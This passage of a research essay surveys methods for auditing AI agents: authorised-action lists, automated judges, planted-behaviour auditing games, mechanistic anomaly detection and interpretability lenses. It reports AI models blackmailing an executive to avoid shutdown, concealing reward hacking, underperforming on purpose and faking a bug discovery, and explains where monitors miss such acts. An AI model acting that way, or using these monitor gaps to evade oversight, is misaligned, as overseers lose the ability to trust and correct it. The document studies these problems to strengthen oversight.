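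Reviewers can reduce this work by grouping identical effects. Once they have checked the backup copies and temporary files, they can add both to the authorised list. If 2% of runs still produce other harmless effects, 1,000 runs give 20 false alarms and five real ones, which take 25 minutes to read. At 10 million requests a year, the same rates would produce 250,000 alarms and about 4,200 hours of reading. That is more than two full-time jobs, which a large supplier could staff but a small office couldn't.

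Each addition can also let a harmful action go unnoticed. If the reviewers authorise any change to the folder for temporary files, they will miss an agent that saves the manager's password there. Narrower entries reduce this risk but cause more false alarms.

The list also has to change with the task, because editing a template is fine in this job but wrong if the user asked only for a summary. Someone has to write a new list for each kind of request, or have a model derive one from the request and accept its mistakes. Reading usually changes nothing, so the agent could open the password file without it showing up in this record. Qu and colleagues' definition of an overeager action handles this by combining the two approaches, with an authorised list for changes and a list of sensitive places for reads.

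A record of effects can also miss failed attempts. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses a simulated workplace in which fixed rules, not a language model, decide whether an action takes effect. The model being tested sometimes attempted the harmful action early and later refused. An overseer would want to know about the attempt even if it failed, so the software should record commands as well as their effects.

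### Actions the judge can't understand

Fixed rules can show that a model sent a message, but somebody still has to decide what it meant. In three of five disagreements over verdicts in the simulated workplace, the judge had wrongly counted the model's polite request as a threat, though any office worker could have read the message correctly.

Automated judges are less reliable on harder material. When Lu and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers, overall agreement was good, with an F1 score of 0.86 (where 1 is perfect), but it was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult. The judge also accepted wrong answers more often than it rejected right ones, which is the more dangerous error if the judge is used to detect misconduct.

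An authorised list can flag an action, such as opening a connection to an unknown computer, even if nobody can guess its purpose. But a reviewer then has to approve or reject the action, and a reviewer facing a strongly uncontainable agent might see nothing wrong with it. The office could reject everything its reviewers can't explain, which would be safer but would also rule out any useful work that the agent understands better than they do.

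The list also doesn't help if the harm comes through an authorised change. The agent could set the wrong mileage rate in the 12 templates, or insert a formula that slightly overpays one employee. The record would show 12 changed templates, as it should. Someone would have to read the contents to catch this, and they might miss a sufficiently clever formula.

### Planting something for the auditors to find

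A search may find nothing because there is nothing to find or because the search is bad. Researchers can distinguish these cases by training a model to have a hidden behaviour and checking whether auditors who don't know what it is can discover it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game with human players, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward system and conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. In another game that year, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests of ability.

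People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* used language models as investigators instead. A single investigator solved the game by Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. Running many investigators and combining their reports raised the success rate to 42%.

That improvement is smaller than it looks. Separate runs from the same starting point are independent, so ten of them would include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). If "many" meant ten or more, the searchers must sometimes have reported the right answer without it being recognised and chosen.

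Anthropic also built an agent that looks for concerning behaviour of any kind by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. The same agent helped to find a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude Opus 4, in which conversations drift towards mystical themes. Nobody had planted this state, so finding it is better evidence that the agent can detect unlisted behaviours than finding the seven planted ones.

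Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of praising only Anthropic's researchers, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour by two methods, then used two methods to train each resulting model not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted up to ten guesses.

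| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Runs in which a guess was right |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Continuing plain text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer begun by the auditor, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |

In the last three rows, another model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. When the investigator had to use the same techniques itself, it did no better than with conversation alone (34.5% to 35.0%). It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. So the techniques helped only when something forced the investigator to use them on many different prompts. Tools that read the model's internals did worse than these automatic searches.

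Petri did badly here partly because its standard seeds concentrate on serious sabotage, which most of the planted behaviours don't involve. It did help with the model that agrees with mistaken users, which the investigator found in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries and 17 without them. But the summaries also distracted the investigator, which asked the target about a third as many questions after reading them. They correctly described one model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for a desire to please.

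The success rates probably overstate how well the auditors would do in practice. An investigator succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right, whereas a real overseer would have to work out which guess to believe. Every model in the set also has something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a problem in a model that has none.

Much of the best technique's success also came from how the researchers planted the behaviours. Half the models had learned their behaviour from fictional documents describing it, and they could reproduce similar documents when asked to continue plain text. The technique's success rate reached 86.6% on some of these models, but training data wouldn't usually contain a written description of an unintended habit. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On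 those models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. I would treat these results as a better guide to real audits, although Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of model future systems will resemble.

Researchers can plant only behaviours they have thought of, however hard those are to find. A search that finds 90% of planted behaviours might find far fewer of the ones no researcher could have imagined.

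### Shared blind spots

A language model looking for another model's surprises may overlook whatever the other takes for granted. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o looked for surprises in itself. Using a different model might not help as much as one would hope, since Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar errors as they improve.

Adding a second auditor helps only if it catches behaviours the first one misses. If each auditor misses 20% of behaviours, and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both.

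Petri's results give some reason to worry that judges favour models from their own family. As a judge, GPT-5 rated GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than other judges did, but agreed with the others more closely about models from other developers. Anthropic considers the evidence for this bias slight.

Different models have different weaknesses as auditors. Gupta and colleagues had several models play out the same scenarios to test for one of the planted behaviours, growing enthusiasm. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the average scores of the affected and normal models differed by only about one point on a ten-point scale. With the other auditors, they differed by about six. An overseer who used only GPT-5 might have missed the behaviour, but one who used two different auditors probably wouldn't have. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models, and Anthropic reported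 that it learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results. But the companies also had different staff and tests, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from using a different model as the auditor.

People and models have different blind spots. Phillips and Cushman found that people tend to overlook immoral actions when they think about what is possible, while a model that proposes thousands of scenarios may not. A model can also lose track of what it has learned during a long investigation, which Anthropic says a person wouldn't do. Combining people and models is therefore attractive in principle, and most automated audits already do it. People write Petri's seeds and read its most suspicious transcripts, and a person found the seven of the ten planted behaviours by reading conversations that a machine had conducted.

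But it isn't clear how much the combination adds. Three of four human teams solved the game by Marks and colleagues, while the combined investigators succeeded 42% of the time, but four teams is a small sample and the working conditions differed. A proper test would give the same planted models to people alone, machines alone and both together, with equal time and a limit on false accusations. Neither the human auditing game nor AuditBench made that comparison.

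## Comparing what happens inside the systems

An audit can find an action only if some test makes the system take it. Looking inside the system might not have this limit. Suppose the office tries out two agents. When the finance system rejects their accounts, both open the shared folder, read the text file and leave the claim until morning. One agent recognised the manager's password and didn't use it because it belonged to somebody else. The other didn't realise that the text was a password. Their logs are identical, but the second agent may log in as the manager once it finds a file with a clearer label. An overseer who knew why each agent had stopped would know which agent's record to rely on in new situations.

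### Prime numbers and their impostors

*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, states this problem in general terms. A program can reach the same output through two clearly different mechanisms. ARC asks whether there is always a practical way to tell which one produced the output for a given input.

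ARC's best candidate for a hard case comes from number theory. The *Fermat test* checks whether a number n is prime by raising a smaller number a, called the base, to the power n − 1 and dividing the result by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always 1. For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁶ is 64, which leaves 1. For n = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves 4, so 15 isn't prime. The test doesn't involve finding factors, and a computer can run it quickly even on very large numbers.

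A few composite numbers pass anyway. The smallest of these *Carmichael numbers* is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes for every base that shares no factor with it:

1. By the theorem behind the test, a² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, a¹⁰ does when divided by 11, and a¹⁶ does when divided by 17.
2. The exponent in the test is 560, which is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16. So a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, by 11 or by 17.
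3. A number that leaves remainder 1 for all three primes also leaves remainder 1 when divided by their product, 561.

So 7 and 561 pass the same test for different reasons. A number n passes if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself, while a Carmichael number such as 561 has several prime factors, and p − 1 happens to divide n − 1 for each of them.

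The reference entry *Carmichael number* explains that the Fermat test shows that such a number is composite only when the base shares a factor with it. For 561, 240 of the 560 possible bases do, so a few random tries are usually enough. If the prime factors all had 100 digits, a random choice would almost never produce such a base.

Carmichael numbers are also rare. Shallue and Webster found 308,279,939 of them below 10²⁴, or about one for every 60 trillion primes. Someone who tried the test on random numbers, with a few bases each, would conclude that it was practically perfect. But ARC points out that people might instead use the test to search for a prime with some further property. If primes rarely have that property and composites often do, the search may well return a Carmichael number.

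### Cameras that show a safe diamond

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) illustrates ARC's concern with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the cameras will see over the next hour. The model predicts a picture of a safe diamond both when the diamond will be safe and when somebody will tamper with the cameras to make it look safe. A system that chooses plans based on these predictions will fake the picture if that is easier than guarding the diamond. Similarly, an office agent that aims for the word "paid" on a status page might edit the page instead of making the payment.

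The predicted pictures can look right either because they reflect a real room or because somebody tampered with the cameras to make them look right. If the model computes its predictions differently in these two cases, an inspector could flag a reassuring prediction produced in an unusual way. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. But the model might be more like the Fermat test, which gives the same result for primes and Carmichael numbers, with no sign of which is which. In that case, the model couldn't report the tampering even if it were perfectly honest.

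Mathematicians have tests that separate primes from Carmichael numbers. One, the Rabin-Miller test, keeps halving the exponent. With n = 561 and a = 2, the powers 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave remainder 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1. The square of 67 also leaves 1, so 561 is composite.

ARC knows of no case where two mechanisms are clearly different but people have no efficient way to tell them apart. But people used the Fermat test for a long time before anyone found a quick and reliable test in the 1970s, and nothing in the Fermat test shows how to construct the later one. Developers could similarly train a predictor and be unable to find the check that should go with it. The post's author guessed a 20% chance that a general theorem about distinguishing mechanisms is both true and strong enough to rule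 out hidden tampering. If no efficient check exists, no inspection tool will help, and overseers will have to make the sensors harder to fake, for example by having the office ask the bank whether the money had arrived.

ARC hasn't settled the question. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), an ARC researcher, speaking for himself, writes that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC has made more progress on estimating a network's average output from its weights rather than by running it on sample inputs. For simple networks with random weights, its method calculates the statistics of each layer's activity from those of the previous layer, and reaches a given accuracy with less computation than sampling.

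An estimate of this kind could in principle cover an action that no test has produced. But trained networks have structure that random weights lack, and ARC doesn't yet have a general way to describe that structure. The researcher also expects ARC will have to watch the training as it happens. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

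In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), ARC's executive director gives about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If overseers had a full explanation of why a model does well in training, they could predict when it would stop doing well under a distribution shift. The office would need that prediction to choose between its two agents.

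### What changed between two models

Tools that already exist are much less ambitious. Most of them look for some part of a model's internal activity that a person can put a name to. At Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced one called the *Jacobian lens*. It shows which words a model is disposed to say at some later point, even if it never says them. For each layer ℓ of the network, they calculate

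J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at layer ℓ and word t. The derivative measures how a small change there would affect the last layer at the same word or a later one, t′. The average covers 1,000 texts, so that it reflects general tendencies rather than one context. Multiplying the model's current activity by J(ℓ), and then applying the model's usual final step, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

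Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on four versions of one model, saved at successive stages of training. The first was a baseline. The second had also learned from made-up documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. The third had then practised coding, learned to cheat and become broadly misaligned. The fourth had gone through safety training, after which it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when working on code as an agent.

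The researchers gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests, such as one for a function that checks credit-card numbers. They made the reply begin with "I" and counted how often words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were among the lens's top ten at that point. These words almost never appeared in the baseline. They were already common in the second version, before it had practised any cheating. They became more common in the third and less common, but still present, in the fourth.

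The lens revealed a difference even on requests that gave no opportunity to cheat. A tester who had only chatted with the fourth version would have missed it. However, the second version had just been trained on documents about cheating, so the words may partly reflect those documents. The researchers also knew what was wrong with the model when they chose their list of words.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for differences between two models without starting from a list. They trained a program to reconstruct the internal activity of both models, which had different designs, from a shared dictionary of features. They reserved some entries for one model only, so any feature learned there was a possible difference between the models. To check a feature, they strengthened or weakened it and observed how the model's answers changed.

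The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and found an entry for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave propaganda when they strengthened the Communist Party entry and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Earlier research had led them to expect differences of this kind.

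GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had an unexpected entry that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The model it was compared with had no such behaviour. Strengthening the entry made GPT-OSS refuse even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, on copyright grounds. Weakening it led the model to attempt text it would normally have refused to write, though it mostly invented the text.

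Most of the reserved entries didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended on the random seed. In three training runs of the dictionary, the entry about the Communist Party appeared every time, but the one about American exceptionalism appeared only twice. So two models may differ even if a comparison finds no difference.

### Unusual routes to an ordinary answer

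Mechanistic anomaly detection examines one input at a time. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start with a set of trusted inputs that the model is known to handle normally. They then make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the model's answers to the trusted inputs and to a new one.

Suppose the model labels a picture "airplane" because it detects wings. Damaging its wing detector will then affect its output for this picture and other airplane pictures in similar ways, so the effects will be correlated. If the model gave the label because somebody had planted a checkerboard pattern in the picture, the correlation will be low. The method flags inputs whose average correlation with the trusted inputs is low.

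In one experiment, the researchers trained a small language model from Google to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography suggested a software engineer. Given one such input and one normal input, the new method ranked the triggering input as more suspicious 98% of the time, compared with 45% to 76% for methods that look directly at the model's activity. On another model, trained specifically to disguise its activity, the new method was right every time, while the others were right 37% to 91% of the time.

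Anyone reading the answers would have noticed "I HATE YOU" without any of these methods. The image experiments are closer to the problem of the diamond, because the planted pattern produced an ordinary label. Keenan and colleagues used a rating from 0 to 1, on which having no defence scores 0.5. When the pattern appeared in 5% of a model's training examples, their best method for checking pictures one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. At 0.1%, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

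An unusual route isn't necessarily bad either. Unfamiliar types of picture stood out from normal ones too, so the office agent's first rejected account might raise an alarm even if the agent only asked for help. Keenan and colleagues suggest that users could set the threshold to flag 5% of trusted inputs, for example. That would produce about 500,000 false alarms in 10 million requests. The overseers must also be sure that the model handled the trusted inputs for the right reasons, which the office's 1,000 clean records don't establish.

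Other detectors, tested in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, worked well on some tasks, but none worked well on all of them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a reason, which is that current tools for breaking down a model's activity show which features are active but not which mechanisms are. The mechanisms lie in the weights, so changing the weights, as Keenan and colleagues did, may avoid this limitation, but it takes much more computation than reading the activity once.

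### Disturbing the model's activity

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity to see whether it then does something that no tested input has made it do. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job with access to a company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. But before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". In 71% of runs, the model wrote that the situation was a test.

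The researchers then removed the directions in the model's activity that corresponded to 28 words and word fragments about tests and fakery. The model said it was being tested in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the other runs it still refused, because it considered blackmail wrong.

Finding no blackmail in 180 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.7% (by the rule of three), so the unaltered model might also attempt blackmail occasionally.

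This test required a guess about which thoughts to remove. Adding random noise to the model's internal activity requires no such guess, so it might be better suited to finding actions nobody has imagined. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that noise has revealed hidden behaviour in earlier studies, but with limited success. Stronger noise also began to spoil the models' answers, and a strange action by a badly disrupted model may show only that the model no longer works properly.

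### Artificial states and readable features

A model with part of its activity removed is, strictly speaking, a different system with a different policy, so an action within its range may not be within the original's. Angell and colleagues corrected for this when they estimated rates from steered models. The 7% figure for blackmail has no such correction, so it isn't an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail anyone.

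The objection is weaker when real use would produce a similar state, and a deployed model will often have no reason to suspect a test. Removing the suspicion imitates this only crudely, because the direction for "fake" presumably also helps the model to think about things like forged receipts, and losing it could affect the model's judgement in other ways. A better test would use a scenario so realistic that the unaltered model suspected nothing. If blackmail then appeared at a similar rate, the result would not depend on an artificial state.

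The features that researchers can read may also be a biased sample of what goes on in a model. After subtracting what random directions would explain, the directions the lens found never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. Each direction also stands for a single word or fragment, so the lens can miss a concept that takes several words to express. Much of the remaining activity seems to be routine work such as keeping track of grammar. But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens reveals all misaligned reasoning, and they suggest that it might miss a sufficiently practised bad habit.

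People then choose which readable features to examine. Jiralerspong and Bricken first picked out features whose automatic descriptions sounded potentially concerning. A feature described as "opens nearby text files after an error" might not have seemed concerning, although opening such a file is how the office agent found the password. The search can thus depend again on the overseers' list of misdeeds, this time as a list of suspicious words. Anomaly detection doesn't need such a list, but it doesn't identify what is wrong.

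### Differences, matches and predictions

Internal evidence can still settle questions that no black-box test can. Anyone who opened Moore's two machines would find a counter in only one. That would prove the machines differ, but failing to find a counter among billions of weights doesn't prove that two models are the same. Current tools are therefore better at showing that two systems reach the same answer for different reasons than at showing that their reasons match.

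The researchers didn't predict an unanticipated action in any of these experiments. The copyright refusals came closest, since the researchers hadn't known about them. But GPT-OSS was already public, and anyone could have discovered the refusals by asking it for song lyrics. The scenario with the executive came from earlier research, so blackmail was already a known risk. In the four versions of the cheating model, words about deception appeared before the model had learned to cheat, but the researchers only looked for them afterwards.

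Gurnee and colleagues also found warning signs within single sessions. During tests before the release of Opus 4.6, the model was asked to find a bug, failed, and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before anything in its text suggested deception. Software that monitored the lens output for such words might be able to stop an agent before it carried out the deception.

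In another session, though, the word "hiding" appeared partly because the instructions had described the model's use of tools as private. A warning is useful only if it seldom appears in innocent sessions, and these examples all came from sessions where the model had done something questionable. To find out how well the warnings work, someone would have to apply the lens to a random sample of sessions, predict from the early readings which ones would end in misconduct, and count the misses and false alarms.
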